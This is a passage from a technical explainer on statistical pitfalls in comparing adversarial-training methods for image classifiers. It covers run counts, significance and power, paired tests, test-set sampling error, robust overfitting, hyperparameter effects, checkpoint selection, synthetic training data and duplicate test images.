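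| Runs | Multiplier $t_{n-1}$ | Half-width of the interval for the mean | True deviation if the paper prints 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ | 0.08 to 0.94 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 $s$ | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ | 0.10 to 0.27 |

Showing that one method is steadier than another takes many more than three runs. With only three each, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. GAT's deviation of 0.08 on CIFAR-100 and FGSM-RS-CS's 0.26 differ by a factor of about three, which could easily be due to chance.

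### Why separate ranges are not a test

When two plus-minus ranges don't overlap, the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on the number of runs, which the ranges don't show. Readers often treat the gap between the ranges as proof.

Suppose two methods have the same deviation $s$ and their ranges just touch, so the gap between the means is $2s$. The standard error of the gap is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, and the gap divided by its standard error is

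$$t = \frac{2s}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = \sqrt{2n}$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. When the ranges just touch, the p-value is 0.18 with two runs per method, 0.07 with three and about 0.0003 with ten. If the printed figures are standard errors instead of standard deviations, $t$ is 1.41 for any number of runs, and the p-value with three runs is 0.23.

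Two methods can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap. With ten runs per method and a gap of one standard deviation between their means, the ranges overlap by half their width, but the p-value is 0.04.

### Welch's t-test on the CIFAR-100 scores

Welch's t-test uses the number of runs and allows each method its own deviation:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_A-\bar a_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}},\qquad \nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

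The second formula gives the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, which determine how large $t$ has to be.

Consider the guarded method that Pan compared with the benchmark's results. It scored 27.15 with a deviation of 0.04 over four runs, and PGD-AT-WA scored 26.90 with a deviation of 0.17 over three. The squared standard error of the gap is 0.0016/4 + 0.0289/3 = 0.0004 + 0.0096 = 0.0100, so the standard error is 0.10 and $t$ is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. The same working for LIET, with a deviation of 0.13 over three runs, gives the second row:

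| Rival | Gap | Standard error | $t$ | Degrees of freedom | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT-WA | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.65 |
| LIET | 0.51 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.21 to 0.81 |

The lead over LIET passes the usual 5% significance threshold, but the lead over PGD-AT-WA does not, even though the plus-minus ranges in the first comparison do not overlap (27.11 is above 27.07).

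In both rows the degrees of freedom are close to 2 because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three runs of the competing method. A thousand more runs of the new method would reduce the first standard error only from 0.100 to 0.098. Retraining PGD-AT-WA several more times would reduce it far more.

Three runs are plenty for large gaps. LIET leads GAT by 4.58 points on CIFAR-100, and $t$ is about 52.

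### Scores that do not follow a normal distribution

These calculations assume that a method's scores follow a normal distribution, and three or four runs are too few to check this. Catastrophic overfitting badly violates the assumption. For ELLE's CIFAR-10 score of 32.46 ± 25.27, the formula gives an interval from −30% to 95%, even though accuracy can't be negative.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 1,000 runs of one small network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a long lower tail, with the worst run about 8 points below the median. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, so a small experiment usually misses this tail and makes the method look steadier than it is.

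Their test, which uses Welch's formulas, still gave false positives at close to the intended rate of 5%, with a maximum of 5.5% across 28 settings. Moderate skew is therefore a smaller worry than runs that fall into two separate groups. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes an agent that scored around 0.80 in the roughly 60% of training runs where it learned its task, and around 0.09 in the rest. Five runs gave no statistical evidence of two groups, and ten gave only suggestive evidence (p = 0.07).

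Some tests avoid assuming that scores are normally distributed by using only the order of the scores or the signs of their differences, but they can't reach significance with three runs. If two methods have three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even when every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method, there are 70 divisions and the smallest p-value is 0.03. For three pairs of runs that share a seed, the smallest p-value is 0.25, which is why *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports the Wilcoxon signed-rank test only for completeness.

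*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) nevertheless includes such a test in its rule for judging small improvements. Du trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing, using the same three seeds for both. The mean gain was 1.82 points, with a p-value of 0.17 under Welch's test and 0.25 under a test that flips the signs of the three differences. On a text dataset, a gain of 1.03 points had p-values of 0.003 and 0.24 under the same two tests. Du concludes that Welch's test is too optimistic.

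The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The sign-flip test would have given a p-value of about 0.25 for a gain of any size, and Du checked for false positives by training the same model twice on the same seeds, so the difference was exactly zero. Du also expects the rule to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the rule needs at least six.

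### Correcting for many comparisons

Pan's table lists 21 rival methods. If a new method were exactly as good as all 21 and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{21}$, or 66%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0024. The lead over LIET has a p-value of 0.02, so it is no longer significant. Someone who had planned only the comparison with LIET before seeing any scores would not need the correction.

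Rankings have the same problem, even without a formal test. The median standard deviation under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 is 0.26 points, so a three-run mean has a standard error of 0.15. If 21 methods were equally good, the best mean would typically be about 0.28 points above the average and 0.57 above the worst. A paper could therefore correctly report the highest accuracy for a method that is no better than the others.

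In Pan and Yao's results, LIET's small leads over FGSM-PGI have p-values of about 0.38 on CIFAR-10, 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on Tiny-ImageNet. None would remain significant after correcting for every pairwise comparison in the table, but together they are stronger evidence because LIET leads on all three datasets.

### The gap that 3, 5 and 10 runs can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For a true gap $\Delta$ and a run-to-run deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per method that gives 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

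$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that only the deviation between independent runs belongs in this formula. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test items, would give a meaningless answer.

The formula is slightly too optimistic for small numbers of runs. These figures allow for that by using the t distribution, with equal numbers of runs for both methods:

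| Runs per method | Detectable gap | If $\sigma$ = 0.15 | If $\sigma$ = 0.17, the median on Tiny-ImageNet | If $\sigma$ = 0.26, the median on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07 $\sigma$ | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.02 $\sigma$ | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.32 $\sigma$ | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Detecting a gap of 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 would take about 28 runs of each method at the median deviation. With three runs each, a test would detect it only about one time in ten. Those detections would also overstate the gap about threefold, because the measured gap usually has to be near 0.6 points to be significant.

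A p-value above 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equal. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test for that claim. The researcher chooses in advance a margin below which a difference would not matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the methods. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus that margin, the methods count as equivalent.

Pan and Yao state, for example, that fast methods match multi-step training. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads PGD-AT-WA by 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.11 and a 90% interval from −0.13 to 0.35. These results support equivalence within 0.5 points, but not within 0.2. Even if the methods were exactly equal, showing equivalence within 0.2 points would require about 30 runs of each at the CIFAR-100 median deviation.

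Knopov and Shvai began with a similar case, in which two training methods with two runs each differed by 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the equivalence margin at 0.01. They estimated that so few runs gave about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each method. They caution that these are order-of-magnitude figures, because they estimated the deviation from the same four runs.

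### The error that comes from the test images

The 10,000 test images are themselves a sample. A different 10,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different score, even for the same trained model. If the model's true robust accuracy on such images is $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.27\times0.73}{10{,}000}} = 0.0044$$

for a score of 27%, or 0.44 percentage points. For a score of 20%, typical of the best methods on Tiny-ImageNet, it is 0.40.

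Averaging over more seeds does not reduce this error. If the test set happens to contain too many easy images, they are easy for every run, so the mean over a thousand runs is too high by the same amount. Likewise, a larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a deviation of 0.44 between 25 trained image generators on a common quality score and 0.14 between repeated evaluations of one generator. Using ten times as many generated images would shrink the second figure but not the first.

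Easy pictures matter less in a comparison, because they raise both methods' scores. Knopov and Shvai separate what cancels from what remains. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between methods A and B on endless new images, and $\Delta(T)$ the average gap on one test set, $T$. Then

$$\Delta(T) = \Delta + d_A(T) - d_B(T)$$

where $d_A(T)$ and $d_B(T)$ are the amounts by which the test set happens to suit each method in particular. If the 10,000 images contain unusually many pictures that suit method A, its lead is too large in every run. The standard deviation over runs gives no warning of this.

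Which error counts depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Error that counts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Will new runs of A beat new runs of B, on average, on these images? | Variation between runs | More runs |
| Will these two trained models keep their order on new images? | Sampling of images | More images |
| Will new runs of A beat new runs of B, on average, on new images? | Both | More of both |

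The Welch tests above apply to the question in the top row, but claims that a training method is better in general belong in the bottom row.

### McNemar's test for two models on the same images

Both scores in the middle row come from the same images, so the gap calls for a paired comparison, which goes through the images one by one. Combining the two errors of 0.44 into a standard error of 0.62 for the gap would wrongly treat the scores as if they came from different sets of images.

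Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only model B does. Images that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap. Following *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), give each image the value 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The mean of these values is the gap, and the mean of their squares is the share of images on which the models disagree:

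$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If only A solves 500 images and only B solves 475, the gap is 25 images, or 0.25 points. The standard error is √975 / 10,000, or 0.31 points, half the figure from the unpaired calculation. McNemar's test treats the 975 images as fair coin tosses, which would split at least as unevenly as 500 to 475 about 43% of the time. A lead of 0.25 points is therefore no evidence that A would also lead on new images.

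The result depends heavily on how often the models disagree. A lead of 25 images would be significant only if they disagreed on at most about 162 images in total. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the gap that a paired test detects with 80% power is about

$$2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{N^2}}$$

which comes to 0.87 points for 975 disagreements. Among the near-ties on the RobustBench leaderboard, the models ranked 19 and 22 differ by 12 images. For that to be significant they could disagree on no more than 37, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks.

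Pan recorded which of 500 CIFAR-10 images survived AutoAttack for 16 healthy robust models and found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between models. If he scored each image only as a success or a failure, and about half survived, two models would disagree on about 9% of images on average, close to the 9.75% assumed in the example above.

Few papers let readers run McNemar's test, because a table of accuracies contains neither $b$ nor $c$. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* could not apply the test to one of its own earlier experiments because the program had saved only overall scores. Readers could run the test if each model came with a file of zeros and ones recording whether it classified each of the 10,000 images correctly.

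A significant McNemar result applies to the two models tested, not to the methods that trained them, because two runs of the same method also disagree on some images and one may do better by luck. With several runs each of methods A and B, a researcher can calculate the share of A's runs that classify each image correctly minus the share of B's runs that do. The standard deviation of these 10,000 differences, divided by 100 (the square root of the number of images), gives the standard error of the accuracy gap on new images.

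### Jordan's study of lucky seeds

The two kinds of error are closely connected. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) asked whether a run with a high test score produces a better model or just one that happens to suit the test images. He trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, without attacks, for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length.

After 64 epochs the mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was below average on the second.

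Jordan's explanation is that each run makes nearly independent errors on different images. One test image, for example, was correct in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the outcomes were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Each uncertain image is like a biased coin that every training run tosses again. The formula for the spread over repeated attacks therefore applies here too, with $p_i$ now the share of training runs that get image $i$ right. For the 64-epoch runs it gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan proves that the small excess measures real differences in quality between the models:

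$$\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\sigma_{\text{test}}^2-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

The result is a deviation of only 0.033 points in accuracy on endless new images. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034.

So choosing the best of many seeds gains almost nothing, at least with stable training. But after only four epochs of training, real differences accounted for most of the spread (0.52 of 0.56 points). They were also large when Jordan adapted a large language model to a small task, which is known to be unstable, and when the test images differed in kind from the training images. On sketches of ImageNet objects, for example, the deviation in true accuracy was 0.257 points.

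None of these models had adversarial training, but the same formula gives a rough check for robust accuracy. If outcomes are independent, two runs disagree on image $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. To produce a standard deviation of 0.15 points, or 15 images, two runs would have to disagree on about $2\times15^2=450$ images. Pan's correlation suggests about 900 disagreements per 10,000 images for models that mostly come from different methods, and runs of a single method should agree more often. Luck on individual images could therefore explain most of the usual spread in AutoAttack scores.

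Repeating Jordan's split with AutoAttack results would be a direct test. The MNIST correlations of Le and Cao suggest that robustness may behave differently from accuracy. Runs with catastrophic overfitting are a clear exception, because the collapsed models really are worse.

### How much of the variance new seeds capture

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of variation across five tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation, two language tasks and predicting how strongly certain molecules bind. They changed one source at a time and trained 200 models for each. To vary the data, they repeatedly drew new training sets from all the available examples and tested on the examples not drawn.

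The choice of data was the largest source of variance. The initial weights, the order of the data and retuning the hyperparameters from scratch each contributed about the same amount, generally less than half as much as the choice of data. In the three classification tasks, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ roughly matched the variation from new data, so most of that variation comes from the limited number of test examples.

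This agrees with Jordan's finding that true quality differs little between seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues found that seeds account for only a small part of the uncertainty, and in both studies the finite test set matters most.

They also calculated how much information repeated seeds add. Suppose every run shares some arbitrary choice, such as the data split or the tuned hyperparameters. The runs' errors then have some correlation $\rho$, and the variance of a mean over $k$ runs is

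$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as runs are added, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. In the most favourable of the five tasks, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights gave about the same precision as two full repeats with new data and new tuning. Varying everything except the tuning did better, with 100 runs matching between 2 and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repeats.

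Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend several random splits in place of one fixed test set. For CIFAR-100, this would add little computation if a group is retraining all the methods anyway, since each run trains a new model whether or not the split changes. But nobody could compare the results with published scores on the standard test images.

In simulations, they also tested rules for deciding that method A is better than method B. Comparing single runs gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a fixed minimum gain kept false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of improvements, because the threshold wasn't adjusted for the number of runs. Their rule estimates how often a run of A beats a run of B, and it favors A only if there is evidence that this share is above one half and could be as high as 75%.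 It gave a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of improvements.

They recommend 29 runs of each method for this rule. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, A beats B in 75% of pairs of runs when A's mean is 0.95 standard deviations higher. At the median standard deviation on CIFAR-100, that is a lead of 0.25 points, the same as Pan's lead over PGD-AT-WA.

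Both Bouthillier and colleagues and Du advise training the two methods on the same seeds and analysing the differences. If a seed helps or harms both methods alike, its effect cancels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Pairing runs by seed works well when the seed also determines the data split. With a fixed split, pairing may cancel little of the variation between runs, because two methods that start from the same weights soon diverge. In the four runs that Knopov and Shvai examined, the two methods' image-by-image scores correlated at 0.878 when the methods shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. Three pairs also leave only two degrees of freedom. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), a paired gain of 0.10 points over three seeds has a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82.

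### Rare failures

A mean and a deviation give no information about a failure that has not happened yet. If a method collapses with probability $q$ in each run, the chance of seeing no collapse in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record:

$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The upper bound on the collapse rate is 53% for the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs, as Pan acknowledges. It is 63% for the three runs that are standard in the benchmark and 26% for ten runs. Showing that a method collapses in fewer than 5% of runs would take 59 runs without a collapse.

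Two of the four runs without the guard collapsed, compared with none of the four runs with it. This is weak evidence for the guard, because if it had no effect, both collapses would fall among the unguarded runs with probability 6/28, or 21%. Pan's two-threshold experiment remains better evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to any fast method with a small reported deviation. A method that collapses in one run out of five has a 51% chance of completing three runs without collapsing.

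## Differences that come from training conditions and selection

A significance test can show that a gap would recur in new runs, but not that the new method caused it. For example, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) introduces AGAT, which uses a stability score to select a share of the training images. On CIFAR-100, AGAT scored 18.74 ± 0.46 under PGD-50 over three runs, compared with 14.21 ± 0.00 for standard PGD training. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference.

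But the baseline is very weak. Rice and colleagues reached 28.1% with the same kind of network against a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255. In the AGAT experiments, even ordinary training without attacks gave a clean accuracy of only 58.46%, while Barz and Denzler (2019) reached 72.18% with a plain 11-layer network in *Do we train on test data?*. The AGAT models probably had too little training or poor settings. AGAT's gain seems real under those conditions, but it is weak evidence that the method would beat a well-trained baseline.

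### Robust overfitting

The late fall in robust accuracy during adversarial training is what Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. They trained with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epochs 100 and 150. On both CIFAR datasets, the decline began after the first cut. These are the accuracies under ten PGD steps:

| Dataset and norm | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall |
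|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |

Rice's group reports the middle figure for the end of training with a deviation of 0.39, which is the spread over the last five epochs, not over separate runs. A plus-minus sign can therefore also describe variation between neighbouring checkpoints.

Catastrophic overfitting shows up under a multi-step attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on images outside the training set.

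Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 came from stopping training before robust overfitting reduced its accuracy. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which many researchers took as a clear improvement on PGD-AT. Its public code stops training after 76 epochs, one epoch after a cut in the learning rate. When Rice's group trained TRADES for longer, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. PGD-AT reached 57.7% at its own best checkpoint under the attack settings from the TRADES paper.

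### Weight decay and other settings

The two methods also differed in weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) listed the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs.

They then changed one setting at a time. These are their results for PGD-AT with a WideResNet-34-10:

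| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

The lowest weight decay lowered accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 points under AutoAttack but hardly changed clean accuracy, so tuning weight decay by clean accuracy would miss the effect. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but robust overfitting began earlier. Earlier overfitting does not fully explain the drop, because 0.0005 was still the best value when Pang's group cut the learning rate before overfitting began.

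Settings of this kind can determine which method appears better. The next table compares PGD-AT with TRADES under AutoAttack, using the same network. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, can use either averages from the current batch ("train" mode) or stored averages ("eval" mode) while the training attack runs.

| Settings | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
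| Both 0.0002, train mode | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 |
| Both 0.0005, train mode | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |
| Both 0.0005, eval mode | 51.93 | 53.80 | +1.87 |
| PGD-AT 0.0005, train mode; TRADES 0.0002, eval mode | 52.19 | 51.54 | −0.65 |

TRADES leads in every row where the two methods use the same settings. PGD-AT appears better in the bottom row, but that row uses the settings of Rice's group for PGD-AT and those of the original code for TRADES. Pang and colleagues say that higher weight decay improves TRADES by about 4 points, but the gain in their tables ranges from 2.0 to 3.8.

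Matching the settings affects some methods more than others. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in train mode added 3.47 AutoAttack points for PGD-AT and 2.89 for TRADES, but only 1.07 for FastAT, a single-step method. A benchmark that used 0.0002 for all three would put PGD-AT at a disadvantage of more than two points relative to FastAT.

Other settings had effects ranging from several points to a few tenths:

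- **Batch size:** on the wide network, increasing it from 128 to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%.
- **Optimiser:** on a ResNet-18, replacing standard gradient descent with Adam, another update rule, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%.
- **Label smoothing:** the best amount added 0.73 AutoAttack points on the ResNet-18.
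- **Batch normalisation mode:** across six networks, switching to eval mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points.

Pang and colleagues report no standard deviations, so the smallest of these effects could be due to chance. The effects of batch size and the optimiser are much too large to be explained that way.

Many later papers use similar basic settings. Zhao and colleagues use the same weight decay (0.0005), batch size (128) and 110-epoch schedule as Pang and colleagues, and the FastAT Benchmark also uses a weight decay of 0.0005. Not all papers follow these settings, as the three very different MART scores on CIFAR-100 show. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold on other datasets, so 0.0005 may not be the best value for CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

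### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

Robust overfitting gives authors a good reason to keep an early checkpoint. If they choose it by its score on the test images, that score will usually be too high. Let $r_t$ be the robust accuracy of checkpoint $t$ on endless new images and $e_t$ its luck on this test set. The published score is then

$$\max_t\,(r_t+e_t)$$

Taking the maximum favours checkpoints with a high $r_t$, but also those with a high $e_t$. Suppose ten checkpoints near the peak are equally robust and their scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest score will be 0.31 points too high on average. Real checkpoints from neighbouring epochs make many of the same errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

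Repeating the training does not reveal the problem, because the same selection inflates the score in every run. The selection can even make the method look steadier. In this example, the highest of the ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.12 points from run to run, compared with 0.2 for a checkpoint fixed in advance.

Rice and colleagues made a rare comparison between choosing a checkpoint with held-out data and choosing it by test score. The checkpoint they chose using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images scored 53.1% on the test images, while the checkpoint with the best test score reached 53.3%. Part of the 0.2-point difference may reflect a truly better checkpoint, because choosing with only 1,000 images is imprecise. They conclude that choosing by test score does not seem to overfit the test set significantly. That is reasonable for a claimed gain of several points, but many leads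 in published tables are no larger than 0.2 points.

If all methods choose their checkpoints in this way, much of the inflation cancels in a comparison, but less of it cancels when one method's accuracy fluctuates more between epochs. Rice's group also trained a model with 500,000 extra images. Its robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points, while the best checkpoint scored 59.8%. Some of those fluctuations are probably real changes in the model, but choosing the best checkpoint can inflate the reported accuracy more when the fluctuations are larger.

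Training for a fixed number of epochs does not always prevent selection on the test set, because an author may have picked that number after looking at test scores. In Rice's reproduction of TRADES, the checkpoint just after the first learning-rate cut had the best test score of all 100 epochs, and the public code stops training at roughly that point.

The usual remedy is to choose checkpoints on held-out training images, as Pan and Yao do, but this leaves fewer images for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) measures the effect on a method that uses held-out images to combine earlier weight updates. On CIFAR-10, its PGD-10 accuracy fell from 55.83% with 1,000 images held out to 54.58% with 8,000. Results also varied with which images were held out. On CIFAR-100, three random validation sets gave C&W scores of 27.04%, 27.14% and 27.30%,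 a standard deviation of 0.13 points. A method trained with images held out could therefore lose a few tenths of a point against a score copied from a paper that held none out.

Hyperparameters can overfit the test images in the same way. Rice's group tried twelve alternatives to its usual learning-rate schedule and compared them by their best test scores. Using a learning rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the cut raised robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%. A similar value, 0.008, gave 53.9%, so much of the gain is probably real. If authors tune a new method this carefully but leave the baseline at its defaults, the method may gain more than half a point unrelated to its central idea.

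### Synthetic training images

Extra training data can raise robust accuracy by several points. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained image generators, labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, and added them to adversarial training. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Under AutoAttack and a further attack, it gave these gains:

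| Dataset | Network | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 30.03 | 33.49 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 21.56 | 26.66 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline is a mean of ten runs with a deviation of 0.39, so a gain of 6.29 points is too large to be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 baseline comes from an earlier paper. The Tiny-ImageNet gain comes partly from additional real data, because the generator was trained on all of ImageNet. Its training data may even include some of Tiny-ImageNet's validation images, since both datasets have the same source.

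Methods that use generated images also need far more computation and a separate model to supply the labels, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. Besides the training method, they therefore differ from methods without generated images in at least three ways, namely training data, computation and the source of labels.

#### Are the generated images too close to the test images?

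Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated images may inflate the scores. (Two of the four authors, Pan and Yao, also wrote the FastAT Benchmark, which forbids synthetic data.) A generator that produces millions of images will make some that closely resemble test images, so a model can in effect train on near-copies of the test set. They report three findings:

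- Large synthetic datasets are more similar to the test images than the original training images are.
- The test images that benefit most from synthetic data are those with the closest matches.
- Training on only the most similar synthetic images, about 1% of the total, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

The first finding would be true of almost any very large dataset. A hundred million new photographs would also include close matches for many test images, and a gain from them would still be real if it carried over to other new photographs. The third finding is more striking because it shows that close matches are enough to produce the gain on this test set. But picking the most similar 1% requires looking at the test images. The full dataset was not selected that way, and it may also help through images that are not close matches.

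Results from Gowal and colleagues suggest that similarity is not the whole explanation. For each of 10,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. For the diffusion model, 29.29% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 29.17% in the test set. The generator therefore had no special tendency to reproduce test images, which it was not trained on. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' first finding, because a much larger set of generated images can contain a close match for most test images even if a typical one is no closer to the test set than to the training set.

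Gowal's group also tried extremely blurry images, drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution fitted to each class. These images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Only 0.22% of them had their nearest neighbour in the test set, so near-copies of test images can hardly explain the gain. The gain is 2.4 times the deviation between baseline runs, but it is also the best result from several mixtures of real and blurry images, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

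Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, offer another explanation. They define a classifier's average robustness, $\mathrm{Rob}$, as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. If $D$ is the distribution of real images and $\tilde D$ that of generated ones, they prove that

$$|\mathrm{Rob}(\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(D)| \le W(D,\tilde D)$$

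Here $W$ is the smallest average distance that the generated images of each class must be moved to turn their distribution into the real one. If two images of the same class are a distance $d$ apart, their distances to the nearest error differ by at most $d$. Pairing each generated image with a real one and averaging gives the bound.

Robustness learned on good generated images should therefore carry over to real images in general, not just to those in the test set. However, the theorem limits a difference in average distance, not in accuracy at 8/255, so the reported accuracy could still be somewhat inflated. Testing the models on new photographs would be the most direct check. The gains from synthetic data are probably mostly real, but they come from the data, so a method that uses generated images needs a baseline trained on the same images.

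### Duplicates in the test set

Extra real photographs carry a more obvious risk, since they may include copies of test images. Many researchers have used 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, as additional training data. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing about 60,000 exact or near copies of CIFAR-100 test images from that collection before training.

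CIFAR-100's own training set also contains such copies. Barz and Denzler used a small network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person inspected the closest pairs. They found that 891 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and 104 had one within the test set. Most were versions of the same photograph with different colours, scaling or position. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 286 and 39. A ResNet-110 misclassified 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

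Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images and tested six networks that had ordinary training. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Original test set | Duplicates replaced | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 27.82 | 31.34 | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 26.05 | 29.24 | 3.19 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 18.95 | 21.48 | 2.53 |
| DenseNet | 18.62 | 21.02 | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.38 | 20.84 | 2.46 |
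| PyramidNet | 17.05 | 19.38 | 2.33 |

The order stayed the same, but the gaps between neighbouring networks changed by 0.06 to 0.66 points. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had been 0.01 points apart changed places. Duplicates therefore shift all the scores in the same direction but by different amounts, which can reverse a very small lead. Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance, because the replacement images are a new sample.

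Duplicates could matter more for robust accuracy, because adversarially trained networks often do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. If one method resisted the attack on 50% of the 891 duplicated images and another on 55%, the duplicates alone would produce a gap of about 45 images, or 0.45 points. A method that memorises more of its training images would benefit most. Running AutoAttack on ciFAIR-100, Barz and Denzler's public test set, would measure the size of the effect.

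### Wrong labels

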